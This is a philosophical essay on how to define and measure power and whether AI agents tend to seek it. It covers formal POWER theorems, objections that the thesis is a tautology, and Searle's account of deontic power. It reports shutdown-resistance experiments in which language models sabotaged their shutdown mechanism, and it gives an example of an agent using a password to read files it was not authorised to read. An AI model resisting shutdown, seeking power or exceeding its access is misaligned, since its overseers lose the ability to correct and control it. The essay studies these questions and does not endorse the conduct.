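The reply in effect defends the second row, and it does rescue the conclusion that most goals favour staying out. But the conclusion now rests on a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, which can't be established by counting states. To that extent Thorstad is right. The third row would apply to a robot that cares only about whether it is in service, not where.

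In Basteck and Lojkine's precise version of the rule, two outcomes count as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The red car and the blue one therefore count as one option only if none of her possible preferences depends on colour. Adding a single colour-sensitive preference, however rare, raises the count from one to two. An average such as POWER handles rare preferences better, because a preference with little weight adds little to the result.

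Applying the rule to an AI system requires knowing which goals its training might produce, how likely each goal is, and which outcomes tend to be good or bad together under those goals. This last factor explains the difference between the rows of the table. Turner and colleagues' model contains no training process, as Thorstad points out in a separate objection to swapping rewards between states. An agent might also care a great deal about which internal process was running, for example if it had come to value a high number in its own memory.

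The number of options also depends on whose outcomes one counts. Basteck and Lojkine use "freedom" for a person's influence over the outcomes that matter to her, and "power over others" for her influence over the outcomes that matter to other people. In an adapted version of one of their examples, Alice, Ben and Cleo pick desks in that order, and Ben likes the window desk best, then the middle one, then the one by the door. Alice can get any of the three desks, so she has three options if one counts her own outcomes. She has two if one counts only Ben's, because he gets the middle desk if she takes the window desk and the window desk otherwise.

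### Do newborns have more power than adults?

One objection from online discussions is that measuring power by a person's options would make babies more powerful than adults. The reasoning is that options can only shrink with age, because life is finite and every decision rules something out.

This is true in some models. In one, a life consists of ten choices between two alternatives, and every sequence of choices leads to a different permanent outcome. At birth a person can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, after nine choices she can reach two, and after the tenth only one. If only the final outcome matters, POWER falls from 1,024/1,025 to 2/3 and then to 1/2. Tarsney's inclusion relation gives the same order, because anything she can do after a choice she could already do before it, by making that choice first.

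But in real life, events outside a person's control also affect what she can do. Someone who recovers from a serious illness or inherits money can afterwards do things that no strategy could have guaranteed her beforehand, so her options have grown even by the inclusion relation's strict standard.

Real newborns also have to wait. Say that a newborn has 18 years without any choices and then picks one of 99 permanent outcomes, while an adult picks one of nine right away. The adult's POWER is 0.9. The newborn's follows from the earlier formula for a corridor, extended to 18 steps of one year each:

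(1 − γ¹⁸)/2 + γ¹⁸ · 99/100

The newborn's score is 0.57 at γ = 0.9, far below the adult's. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.91, slightly above the adult's, and the two scores are equal at γ of about 0.989. So the objection succeeds only if γ is very close to 1. Even then, it assumes that the newborn will choose optimally. On Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER, which considers only the policies an agent knows about, she would score about 1/2.

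The patient version makes some sense as a measure of potential, which is what people mean when they say a baby has her whole life ahead of her, but it is a bad measure of what anyone can do now. An argument about what an AI system could do to people within a year should use a discount rate or horizon that fits a year.

The comparison also sounds wrong because it averages over every goal a person might have had, without regard to which goal she actually has. A surgeon who always wanted to be a surgeon has fewer careers open to her than she had as a child, but she is in a much better position to get what she wants.

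### Whose expectations set the weights

Observers usually don't know exactly what an agent wants, so they have to weight its possible goals by how likely each seems. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, call the resulting kind of power "goal agnostic", to distinguish it from control over resources and from being well placed to achieve one fixed goal. An agent has goal agnostic power if, by the observer's probabilities, it is likely to get what it wants. An observer might think it likely that a stranger wants food or social status, and unlikely that he wants the number of carbon atoms on Earth to be prime.

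Suppose the delivery robot is permanently stuck in the kitchen and wants exactly one of eleven outcomes, the kitchen or one of the ten shelves. A visitor who has no idea which one it wants puts the chance that the robot has what it wants at 1/11. The technician who built it to serve coffee might put that chance at 90 percent. They agree on every fact about the building and about what the robot can do, but the visitor thinks the robot is almost powerless and the technician thinks it is doing very well.

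Levinstein and Rushing make a similar point about the US presidency. Holding the office makes it easier to reduce carbon emissions but harder to play professional baseball or avoid the press. They suggest that most people would accept an easy 10 million dollars, whereas many would actively avoid becoming president. So how much goal-agnostic power the office confers depends on how common one thinks each aim is. They consider this kind of power relevant to forecasting what an AI system might do, but less directly connected to the danger the system poses, because the system will act on the goals it has, whatever anyone expected them to be.

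## Testing whether "agents seek power" is true by definition

If "power" means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, it may seem obvious that any agent with goals will want it. "Agents seek power" would then be a tautology, which is true by definition and so predicts nothing. Both critics and supporters of the AI argument have worried about this, but not all of them had the same problem in mind.

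### Where people have seen a circle

The most general complaint is that most definitions of power are circular. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, reviews definitions by social scientists and philosophers and finds that most reduce to "one has power if one can". Dahl, for example, defines A's power by what A can get B to do. But "can" means the same as "has the power to", so these definitions rely on the concept they are meant to explain.

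Parietti accepts some circular definitions. If humans are the rational animals, then rational animals are humans, but this is harmless because we learn something about humans from "rational" and "animal". With power, he thinks, we get only an inference from an example. A minister who can get a bill through parliament has that power, so she has some power. This inference is a reasonable way to detect power, but it leaves open what power is. Words such as "capacity" and "disposition" don't help, because we also understand them through "can". They can also give the wrong answer, since someone without a guitar may have the capacity to play one but lack the power to annoy people with it.

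He instead treats power as possibility, the opposite of necessity. A person has power if several courses are really open to her and she is aware of them. If she only imagines them, she is deluded, and if they exist but she can't perceive them, she has no meaningful power.

POWER does take "can" for granted. A Markov decision process lists the available actions and their results before anyone calculates POWER, so the formula can't explain what it is to be able to do something. It combines many particular abilities into one number. It also handles the guitar example, because a model of someone without a guitar contains no action that leads to music. The version of POWER that considers only the policies an agent knows about meets much of the awareness requirement.

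Parietti holds that people are powerful because they can set their own ends freely, whereas in a Markov decision process the reward function fixes the agent's end from outside. Someone who agrees with him could say that POWER measures something other than power. But that wouldn't make it true by definition that agents seek POWER, just as a circular definition of "height" wouldn't make it true by definition that children want to be tall.

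A second complaint, the one people usually mean, is that power is useful only by definition. Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" invites this complaint. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, points out that one can define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. That definition makes power certainly worth having and makes it easy to establish that power helps with most goals, but it also makes that thesis uninteresting.

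The remaining complaint is technical and came from the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, who pointed out a problem with how Turner had interpreted his early results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a 2019 post, he thanked them and admitted that one of his theorems was "a bit tautological". That theorem divided an agent's POWER among the paths it could take. For example, at a junction with three doors and uniformly distributed rewards, each room is best for a third of goals, and its average reward when it is best is 3/4. Each room therefore contributes 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/4 to the junction's POWER of 3/4.

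As a comment under the post explains, the theorem stated that if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. At a junction like this one, the factor of 2 is there because a room's average reward when it is the best must lie between 1/2 and 1. But calculating the contribution of 1/4 requires already knowing that the room is best for a third of goals, so the theorem used the probability of being optimal to derive a bound on that same probability.

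Turner knew of no mistake in the proofs, but he softened his claims. The later version removes this particular circularity by stating conditions on the layout of the environment that anyone can check without knowing how often each path is optimal. An appendix addresses the suspicion that optimal policies "tautologically" seek POWER and gives a counterexample.

### Five claims in one phrase

Part of the disagreement arises because "agents seek power" can stand for any of these claims:

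1. Power helps with many goals.
2. Positions with more options have more POWER.
3. Most goals favour moving to positions with more POWER.
4. Systems that come out of training will make such moves.
5. Money, offices and computing capacity provide such positions.

If power is defined as the ability to achieve many goals, then the claim that power helps with many goals is true by definition. Even then, "helps" has to mean that power is worth having once one has it, since the drawbacks of getting it may outweigh the benefits. The other four claims do not follow from the meaning of "power".

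When one junction has the same doors as another plus one more, the claim that more options mean more POWER is almost trivial. The junction with the extra door has at least as much POWER under any distribution over goals, because adding an outcome can't make the best one worse.

The case is less trivial when the options differ. Suppose one door leads only to the kitchen and another leads to a choice between the storeroom and the dock. If every goal in the distribution rewards only the kitchen, the first door has more POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting how many rearrangements of a distribution give each door more POWER. Moving the reward from the kitchen to the storeroom, or to the dock, produces two other distributions, so the second door has more POWER in two of the three.

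They prove that a state never loses this vote if what an agent can do from it includes a relabelled copy of everything worth doing from the other state. "Worth doing" excludes courses of action that are not uniquely best for any goal, such as going back and forth for ever between two rooms when the agent could stay in the better one. If rewards are independent and all have the same distribution, rearranging them changes nothing, so there is only one voter and the result holds for that distribution.

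A theorem also follows from definitions. Tarsney answers the same charge against his own results by saying that they are tautologies only in the sense that all mathematical truths might be. A more useful reply is that a theorem with conditions lets us predict something once we find a situation that meets them.

### Why most goals can favour less POWER

The claim that most goals favour moving to positions with more POWER is false in some environments. The 2019 post shows this with a student choosing what to do after school. She can go to college and then take one of two careers, or go to trade school and then either take a third career or go to college.

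Suppose each career is permanent and has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and that the schools themselves carry no reward. At college she has two careers to choose from, so her POWER there is 2/3. At trade school she can still reach all three, although two of them take an extra step. Her POWER there is

1/2 + γ²/4

This approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, and it exceeds 2/3 whenever γ is above about 0.82.

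A patient student therefore has more POWER at trade school. But for two thirds of goals, the best of the three careers is one of the two college careers, and a student with such a goal should go straight to college because trade school would only delay her. Trade school is the right first step for only the remaining third. These shares are the same at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

POWER and the count of goals give different results because POWER is an average, so it depends on the size of the gains and losses. At γ = 0.99, students who want a college career lose less than 0.01 on average by starting at trade school, while students who want the trade career gain 0.25 on average. The minority's gains outweigh the majority's losses in the average, but a count of goals favours the majority's choice.

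Who is uncertain about the goal also matters. If the student doesn't yet know which career she will like, she is in the position of Kreps's person choosing a menu, and at γ = 0.99 she does better on average by starting at trade school. In the theorems, the agent knows its goal and only the observer doesn't. An agent that knows for certain both what it wants and how to get it has no reason to keep other options open.

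Few real agents know the second of these things. Another comment under the post suggests that powerful positions may be robust: if a position is connected to most others, closing some of the routes still leaves ways around. The example bears this out. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both college careers will disappear, that the student finds out after her first step, and that she can't switch from college to the trade. She should start at trade school if

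0.1t > 0.9(1 − γ)c

where t is her reward for the trade career and c her reward for the better college career. (She should also start there if t is nearly as high as c or higher.) At γ = 0.99, this raises the share of goals that favour trade school from 33 to 94 percent. At γ = 0.9 it raises it only to 40 percent, because an impatient student minds the delay more. So the counterexample is a real one, but it depends heavily on the agent's certainty about its route.

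### When most goals do favour more options

The theorem of Turner and colleagues does not cover the student's choice, because college lies on both routes. Their result about what "tends to be optimal" requires both the relabelled copy on the larger branch and that the agent can reach the states on either branch only by choosing that branch now.

If trade school no longer led to college, the choice would be such a fork, with two careers on one side and one on the other. The theorem then holds for every pattern of rewards. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three careers in six ways, and four of these give the 3 to a college career. If two careers are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, there are three possible assignments. One strictly favours college and the other two are ties, so college is still optimal at least as often as trade school.

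Environments rarely have such exact symmetry. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, for agents so patient that they care only about their long-run average reward. It compares only the places where an agent could end up, not what happens on the way. It implies that such an agent tends not to end up in any given permanent state if there are others to choose from. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive even though few resemble the game's own score.

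This second theorem describes where patient agents end up, not the route they take. A robot that tends not to end up in the middle of the kitchen may still cross it. Shutdown is different because nothing follows it, so an agent that wants to end up elsewhere has to avoid it altogether. But as Thorstad's Dreamland showed, a model can meet all the conditions and still give a strange result if it divides up the outcomes strangely.

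Tarsney reaches related results without a discount rate. He considers an agent that maximises its expected utility and whose goals come from some unknown distribution. The distribution must not favour any outcome over another, must not rule out any goal in advance, and must give no probability to complete indifference. Given a choice between two positions, this "random agent" behaves as follows:

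| How the larger set of lotteries compares with the smaller | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It strictly contains the smaller set | More likely than not to choose the larger |
| It contains the smaller set and extends it in every direction | Chooses the larger with probability 1 |
| It strictly contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set | At least as likely to choose the larger as the smaller |
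| It contains a relabelled copy and extends it in every direction | More likely than not to choose the larger |

"In every direction" means that, from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could shift a little probability towards whichever outcome it prefers. Suppose chance will put a robot in one of three rooms, each equally likely, and these are the only possible outcomes. Being able to pick the room itself would extend the robot's options in every direction, and every agent that isn't indifferent between the rooms would want that choice.

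Such an agent would even take a risk to gain the choice of room, which is a stronger claim than that power is nice to have. Suppose an attempt fails with probability p and leaves the robot in its least favourite room. If the robot values one room at 1 and the other two at 0, waiting for chance gives it 1/3 on average, so it should make the attempt whenever p is below 2/3. If it values two rooms at 1 and the third at 0, waiting gives it 2/3, so it should make the attempt only if p is below 1/3.

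These comparisons cover few real choices, and Tarsney proves that a better measure can't fill the gaps. No ranking of all positions guarantees that random agents are more likely to choose a higher-ranked position over a lower one and equally likely to choose either of two positions ranked level. The proof uses the earlier pair of positions, where an agent can rule out one of three outcomes in the first and make one of them more likely in the second. Easy-to-please agents prefer the first position and hard-to-please agents prefer the second, so a complete measure has to assume something about which goals are common.

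The exception is a position close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent that can bring about any outcome with 99 percent certainty can expect at least 99 percent of the value of whichever outcome it prefers most. Tarsney concludes that most agents would be tempted by such a position, unless their prospects were already very good or gaining it required a very large sacrifice. He adds that we can infer little from this about a world with many competing parties, where even the most powerful can't hope to come close to absolute power.

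Here the tautology charge is again partly right. No goal gives an agent a reason to avoid absolute power, because an agent that has it can get whatever it wants, and this is close to true by definition. The prediction that agents will seek a position becomes safer as that position gets closer to absolute power, and the main uncertainty becomes whether any AI system will have a good chance of reaching it.

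In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studies agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their desires and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

A small example reproduces the bias against chance. Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen, go to the dock, or flip a coin to choose between the storeroom and the corridor. If the rewards for the four places are independent and uniformly distributed, the kitchen and the dock are each the best option for about 35 percent of goals, and the coin flip for only 29 percent. The coin flip's expected reward is the average of two rewards, so it is less often extreme and therefore less often the highest of the three.

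The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes is close to what Tarsney calls power, so their disagreement about whether agents seek power seems to be partly about what the word "power" means. Their substantive disagreement is about whether a preference for larger sets of choices supports a prediction about resources.

### What trained systems will do

We can't use a theorem about most goals to predict what a trained system will do until we know how the system got its goals. Thorstad objects that what would be optimal under most permutations of an agent's goals is weak evidence of what the agent will do with the goals it has. Similarly, most rearrangements of the letters in a recipe are gibberish, but that doesn't make the recipe itself likely to be gibberish. The people who train a delivery robot don't choose its rewards at random.

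Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They note that counting every permutation once is a choice, and that some may be likelier than others in practice. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Their theorems assume optimal policies in fully observed environments, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give the agent only partial information.

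Later work tries to close both gaps. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing some of its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. They show that, for many such decision-makers, most parameter settings lead to the larger set of outcomes. This result covers agents that make mistakes or settle for "good enough". It doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because it still counts parameter settings, and training doesn't pick these at random.

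Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár come closer in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Training then settles the agent's preferences in familiar situations but leaves much open in new ones. For example, the delivery robot might have worked only in the old part of a building and now face four new rooms and an off switch it has never used. If its goal is equally likely to rank these five outcomes in any order, being off is best in only one case out of five.

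The argument's weak point is its assumption of equal probability. Systems apply what they have learned to new situations, sometimes well and sometimes badly, so a robot that learned to obey stop commands in the old building will probably not treat the new switch as one more random outcome. But the argument does show that we need to find out how training shapes a system's goals in situations that training left out.

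Turner has since written that he sometimes fantasised about retracting his paper on optimal policies, because it might mislead people into thinking that such policies help to forecast what reinforcement learning produces. One of his reasons is that reward changes how a system behaves during training, but the system doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward.

Experiments show that training can give agents goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having fewer unwatered tomatoes in view and put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

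The key collector apparently valued keys themselves, and its hoarding got in the way of opening chests. Because keys usually help with other goals, someone who saw only the hoarding might conclude that it was seeking options as a means. To confirm that an agent wants options as a means, an experimenter would have to check whether it stops acquiring them once they no longer serve its goal.

Thorstad argues that such errors don't show that more capable systems will have drastically bad goals, because the examples often involve very simple agents, and language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a system, like a person, can answer a hypothetical question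 correctly and still act differently in the middle of a long task.

Shutdown tests measure how systems behave. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished (*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, 2025). Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in one condition up to 97 percent of the time, and some did so even when told not to interfere. The rates varied considerably with the wording and placement of the instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar set-up in the same year and found that the models they tested complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

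Trained models sometimes avoid shutdown, which no definition could have established. The reason is less clear. A model might reason that it can't finish the task if it is shut down, it might have learned to get around any obstacle, or it might misjudge which instruction takes priority. The theorems describe only the first of these, where staying on is a means to finishing the task.

One could separate these explanations by varying what shutdown would prevent. If a model resists shutdown to finish its task, it should stop resisting once the task is complete or another system has taken it over. The student's choice suggests another test, in which a system can reach its goal directly or take a detour through a position with more options. A system that seeks options only as a means should go straight to its goal when the direct route is certain, and take the detour more often as that route becomes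 less reliable. If it takes the detour every time, it has probably come to seek options for their own sake, and results about most goals wouldn't explain its behaviour.

### Whether money, offices and computing capacity bring options

People who worry about AI systems seeking power usually have concrete things in mind, such as money, servers or a position of authority. Whether these give an agent more options is an empirical question. Tarsney considers three candidates, and each needs some idealisation.

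The claim comes closest to being true by definition in the case of survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one lottery remains for it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival can only add options. That assumption is roughly right, but an idle robot can still block a narrow corridor that would be clear if the robot had been scrapped.

Information also adds options, or at least takes none away, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it and act as before. In practice, however, other people may respond to what an agent knows. For example, a murderer may act against a witness who saw his face, even if she chooses to ignore what she saw.

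The link is weakest for all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing capacity. Tarsney treats them as possible ways of extending an agent's options in every direction, but grants that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every end. For example, wealth doesn't help someone who wants to live without possessions, and extra servers do little for a system that is waiting for a person's signature.

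High office can reduce what its holder is able to do. Parietti mentions the Earl in Mervyn Peake's Gormenghast novels, who heads a castle's hierarchy but has to follow a ritual so strict that he is as powerless as everyone else. Following Arendt, he makes a similar point about the leader of a totalitarian state, who would undermine the structure that keeps him in place if he departed from the ideology. Both men dominate others but have few options. Anyone who argues that an AI system would gain power from a certain position therefore has to describe what the system could do there that it couldn't do before.

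### The same dispute about fitness

Biologists have faced a similar charge. If "the fittest" are those that survive, then "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty defended a well-known answer, that fitness is a propensity, an organism's tendency to leave a certain number of offspring in a given environment. The actual number may be higher or lower. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, her sister was no fitter.

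On this account, "fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring" is still close to a definition. The work of biology is to find out what makes an organism fitter, such as dark wings on a moth that rests on sooty bark, and to explain how such traits spread. A fitter organism can also leave fewer offspring than a less fit one, so fitness isn't just a description of how many offspring an organism left.

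Part of this answer works for power. POWER depends on the layout of an environment, not on what the agent goes on to do, so an agent can have a lot of it and achieve little. The claim that power helps with many goals is like the near-definition about fitness, while the claim that computing capacity gives an AI system more options is like the discovery about wings. Parietti would still say that "propensity" is another word for what something can do, but biologists can discover that dark wings help without a definition that avoids "can".

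The comparison breaks down because the two measures average over different things. Fitness averages over events that could happen to an organism, such as a storm or a good summer, while POWER averages over goals, most of which the agent doesn't have. An organism's fitness therefore bears directly on how it is likely to do, but an agent's POWER bears on its behaviour only if its actual goal is typical of those in the average. Natural selection also explains why fitter traits spread, whereas the theorems don't explain how training gives a system goals that favour more options.

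The claim that power helps with many goals is therefore a tautology, and it can't support a prediction without further evidence. The tautology charge fails against the theorems, because the student's choice shows that an agent can have good reason to pass up POWER. It also fails against the claims about trained systems and about money, offices or computing capacity, because those could turn out to be false. An argument about real AI systems depends on the evidence for those claims.

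## Searle: power as rights and duties that people recognise

Money or an office gives a person options only because of how other people treat it. The American philosopher John Searle explained how this works in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and applied the explanation to power in chapter 7 of *Making the Social World* (2010). On his account, much of the power in a society consists of rights and duties that exist because people recognise them.

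When a judge takes office, her body and mind stay much the same, but she can now send people to prison.

### How a person becomes a judge

In *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, a 2002 talk, Searle starts with cooperation, which humans share with wolves and other social animals. Agents have what he calls collective intentionality when they share a belief or an intention and are aware of sharing it. People can also jointly give an object a function, as when several of them use a log as a bench. The log works as a bench because it is long and solid.

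In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) compares a knife with a twenty-dollar bill. The knife cuts because of its structure, while the bill buys things because people collectively accept it as money. He calls the bill's function a status function, which a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Being a judge is also a status function, since Lind could not settle a lawsuit, however strong or skilled she was, if nobody accepted her as a judge.

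Searle describes how a physical thing gains a status with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is a qualified woman who has taken an oath, Y is a judge, and C is the legal system of her state. He calls a rule of this form constitutive because it creates the activity it governs. Checkmate, for example, is impossible without the rules of chess, whereas people could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use.

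The formula also applies to its own results. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the example of a wedding, where certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. In Lind's court, ink on paper counts as her signature, and her signature at the bottom of a form counts as a search warrant.

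Lind's status as a judge depends on people accepting it, but it is still a fact that anyone can check, and a defendant who thinks she isn't a judge is mistaken. People can also give someone a status without an existing rule. If a group won't decide anything until Sally arrives, its members are already treating her as the boss.

Searle came to think that people create and maintain every status function by Declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. A chair who says "The meeting is adjourned" adjourns it by saying so. This is why he thinks institutions require language or other symbols. Football players could keep score with stones instead of words, but the stones would then be symbols, because a point exists only through its representation.

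A status carries rights, duties, permissions and authorisations, which Searle calls deontic powers, from a Greek word for duty. Some are positive, such as Lind's right to issue warrants, and others are negative, such as her duty to give reasons for her decisions. Altınörs (2023), in *John Rogers Searle’ün “Deontik Güç” Kavramı*, adds that Searle recognises conditional and disjunctive deontic powers. Lind's right to a pension if she serves for ten years would be conditional, and her authority to fine or imprison an offender, but not both, would be disjunctive.

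Deontic powers work by giving people reasons to act. If Lind summons you as a witness and you recognise her as a judge, you have a reason to go even if you would rather stay at home. Searle calls this a desire-independent reason. In Searle's example, the chair of his department asks him to serve on a committee. Because he recognises the chair's position, he has a reason to agree, even if committees are boring and nobody will punish him for refusing.

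When Searle drinks a beer, his reason is that he wants it. When he has an obligation, he recognises the reason first, and recognising it can then make him want to act. He admits that people often recognise their obligations and do nothing about them. But he thinks theories that reduce institutions to stable patterns of self-interest leave out this kind of reason.

### Power over other people

Parietti quotes Searle's more general definition. Roughly, one person has power over another with respect to an action if she can intentionally get him to do what she wants regarding it, whether or not he wants to. Parietti prefers this to Dahl's definition because it specifies the action and mentions intention, though he finds it just as circular.

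The definition is about what someone can do, so a person can have power without using it. Lind has power over a witness she could summon but never does. The word "intentionally" excludes side effects. If her rulings annoy a local firm so much that it moves away, she has caused its workers to look for new jobs, but she hasn't exercised power over them.

Deontic power only partly overlaps with power over people. When a summons brings a reluctant witness to court, Lind exercises both. Her duty to give reasons and her permission to use the court library are deontic powers that give her no power over anybody. If a defendant has fled abroad, she still has the right to order him into court but can't get him there.

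A robber with a gun, by contrast, has power over his victim but no right to it. Money is a mixed case. It is a status function, but as Searle says, the rich mostly get their way by offering what others want, so people comply for reasons that depend on their desires.

Searle claims that all status functions create power. This can be true only if "power" is taken broadly to include duties and permissions, and perhaps not even then. *On Power, Conventions, and the Varieties of Normativity* gives the example of a medal. It is fitting for a hero to receive one, regardless of what powers it brings. Searle partly concedes this in *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange with the philosopher Barry Smith about Searle's book of the same title, where he allows that some powers have become mere honours.

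Social pressure is a difficult case, because nobody in particular seems to exert it. Searle insists that anyone who speaks of power should be able to say who has it, over whom, and what they can get those people to do. Loddo, in *The Background Power in Searle's Social Ontology*, explains that Searle introduced this requirement and the one about intention in response to the French theorist Michel Foucault, to avoid treating power as a pervasive force that belongs to nobody.

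Searle's solution is what he calls background power. People absorb unwritten norms about dress, sex, speech and opinion, and anyone who breaks them risks a reaction from anyone else. So potentially everybody has this power over everybody, and the intention they share is that "we conform". For example, Searle says others are exercising power over him if he wants to wear a dress but doesn't because of how they might react, but not if he doesn't want to wear one.

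Loddo doubts that the intention is always there. Someone may burst out laughing at a man's clothes without meaning to, and the man may never wear them again. Searle could answer that the laugh isn't an exercise of power, but then much of the pressure to conform won't count as power either.

Loddo also points out that an ancient Roman Searle might have wanted to wear a toga, which is much like a dress. Norms influence what people want, and nobody then needs to threaten them. By Searle's test, no power has been exercised over someone whose wishes have adapted to the norms. Lukes disagrees, because he counts shaping how people see their options as a form of power. Searle's requirement makes sense for finding out whom to hold responsible, but it is less useful for finding out how free people are.

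### What a burglar can do and a judge may do

Suppose Lind's court keeps evidence in a safe. Lind has the key and the right to use it. A burglar who knows how to crack the safe can also open it, but he has no right to. If the state dismisses Lind and she still has the key, she can open the safe but no longer has the right to. Her successor has the right but can't open it until somebody gives him a key. Like the burglar, an AI agent that uses a password to read files outside its authorisation has the ability but not the right.

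Lind and the burglar have the same option of opening the safe, but other people have reason to treat them differently. A guard who recognises Lind's office has a reason to let her pass and a duty to stop the burglar. A lack of authority therefore often leads to a lack of ability, for instance when the court changes the lock after the dismissal. It doesn't always do so, since for one weekend Lind has the ability without the authority.

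Marrying a couple is a harder case. Searle mentions that in California certain words count as getting married only if a qualified official is present. Suppose Lind is such an official. The burglar can put on her robe, stand in her courtroom and say exactly what she would say, but the couple will still be unmarried, because Lind's status gives her the ability to marry people as well as the permission.

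Similarly, three hundred people in a pub can vote on a text, but they haven't passed a law unless people accept them as a parliament. In such cases the status makes the act possible, so anyone who loses the status loses an option as well as a permission. On the Saturday after her dismissal, for example, Lind can still open the safe but can't perform a marriage.

Even here, "can" and "may" remain different. Suppose the rules forbid Lind to hear a case about her own brother, but she hears it anyway and rules in his favour. In many legal systems her ruling stands until a higher court sets it aside. Her office enabled her to make the ruling, although she had no permission to do so. The burglar's ability to open the safe is physical, Lind's ability to rule comes from her office, and permission is separate from both. Searle's term "deontic power" covers both permissions and the abilities that offices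 create, so it can hide this difference.

### False judges and missing objects

Smith objects that people can be wrong about who has a status, which should be impossible if acceptance creates it. Lind, for example, might have forged her law degree without anyone noticing for ten years. In Smith's own example, a man murders the owner of a house, hides the body and alters the records, so people accept him as the owner even though he isn't.

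Searle replies that the criteria people accept take priority over what they believe in a particular case. A counterfeit bill isn't money, even if every shopkeeper takes it, because it doesn't meet people's criteria for money. For the same kind of reason, Lind was never a judge.

This answers the objection, but it also shows that having a right differs from being treated as having one. For ten years the police carried out Lind's orders and people went to prison. To explain what she was able to do, we need to know how people treated her. The forgery affects what she was entitled to do and what will happen once somebody finds out.

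Smith's best-known objection is that many statuses have no X, meaning no person or object that people count as having the status. People count Lind as a judge, but once her salary is in the bank, it is hard to say what they count as the money. Smith argues that a trace on the bank's computer disk only represents the money, because nobody can buy anything with the trace. Debts raise the same problem, because an IOU is only a record of a debt.

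Smith also imagines a family that acquires a painting in Amsterdam and keeps it in its cellar for 90 years without any documents. If investigators later establish that the family is the rightful owner, then the family owned the painting all along, even though no record existed that could count as its ownership.

Searle concedes that computer records and credit cards represent money and are not money themselves. But he denies that a status needs a lasting object. If he makes a promise on Tuesday, he finishes speaking that day, but the obligation lasts until he keeps the promise. He says that "X counts as Y in context C" was only ever a useful reminder that facts about status depend on people's attitudes, and that he can state the theory without it.

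The reply is good enough for a theory of power, because rights and duties are what matter here. It leaves a simpler formula from Searle's 1995 book, which *The Contract of Language* (Leezenberg 2011) quotes as "We accept that S has the power (S does P)". In the painting example, "we accept" must refer to general rules of ownership, since nobody was thinking about that particular cellar.

### Why political power comes from below

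Lind's power to imprison people depends on others carrying out her orders. A police officer has to arrest the defendant, and a prison governor has to admit him. If everyone stopped acting on her orders, she could no longer imprison anyone. Searle argues more generally that political power consists of status functions, which need collective acceptance, and so all political power comes from below, even though rulers exercise it from above. Hannah Arendt makes a similar claim about the support that rulers need.

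His main examples are the collapse of communism and the end of apartheid in South Africa, where he thinks the key element was that large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance. Individuals usually feel powerless because one person withdrawing acceptance changes very little. Searle thinks this is why revolutionaries work so hard to create a shared identity, such as class consciousness. In a healthy political system, people take offices and courts for granted and hardly notice that they accept them.

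Acceptance doesn't require approval. Many Americans did not want George W. Bush as president, and some thought he had gained the office illegitimately, but with few exceptions they continued to recognise its powers. Leezenberg argues that Searle stretches this idea too far. He cites Searle's treatment of "You're fired!", in which the employer and the employee jointly stop accepting that the employee has the job. But the employee may consider the dismissal unjust and be unable to challenge it.

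In his later book, Searle writes that many people in Nazi Germany did not endorse its institutions but went along with them out of nationalism, indifference, prudence or apathy. Leezenberg objects that Searle blurs the line between legitimate power and domination by counting this as acceptance.

Searle can answer that he is explaining what keeps institutions going, not whether they are just. But his account also has an internal problem. He says that an occupying army has no political power over people who obey it out of fear and prudence, because they act on reasons that depend on their desires. Germans who went along with the regime out of prudence had the same kind of reason. If they accepted its institutions, it is hard to see why the occupied population doesn't accept the army's. If they didn't, the regime had much less acceptance than his theory seems to require.

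The best repair is to drop the assumption that everyone must accept an institution in the same way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that officials must treat the basic rules of a legal system as binding, while ordinary citizens need only obey. The police officer must see Lind's order as giving him a duty, but the defendant can see it as a threat. On this version, the power still comes from below, but it may depend on recognition by only a fairly small part of the population.

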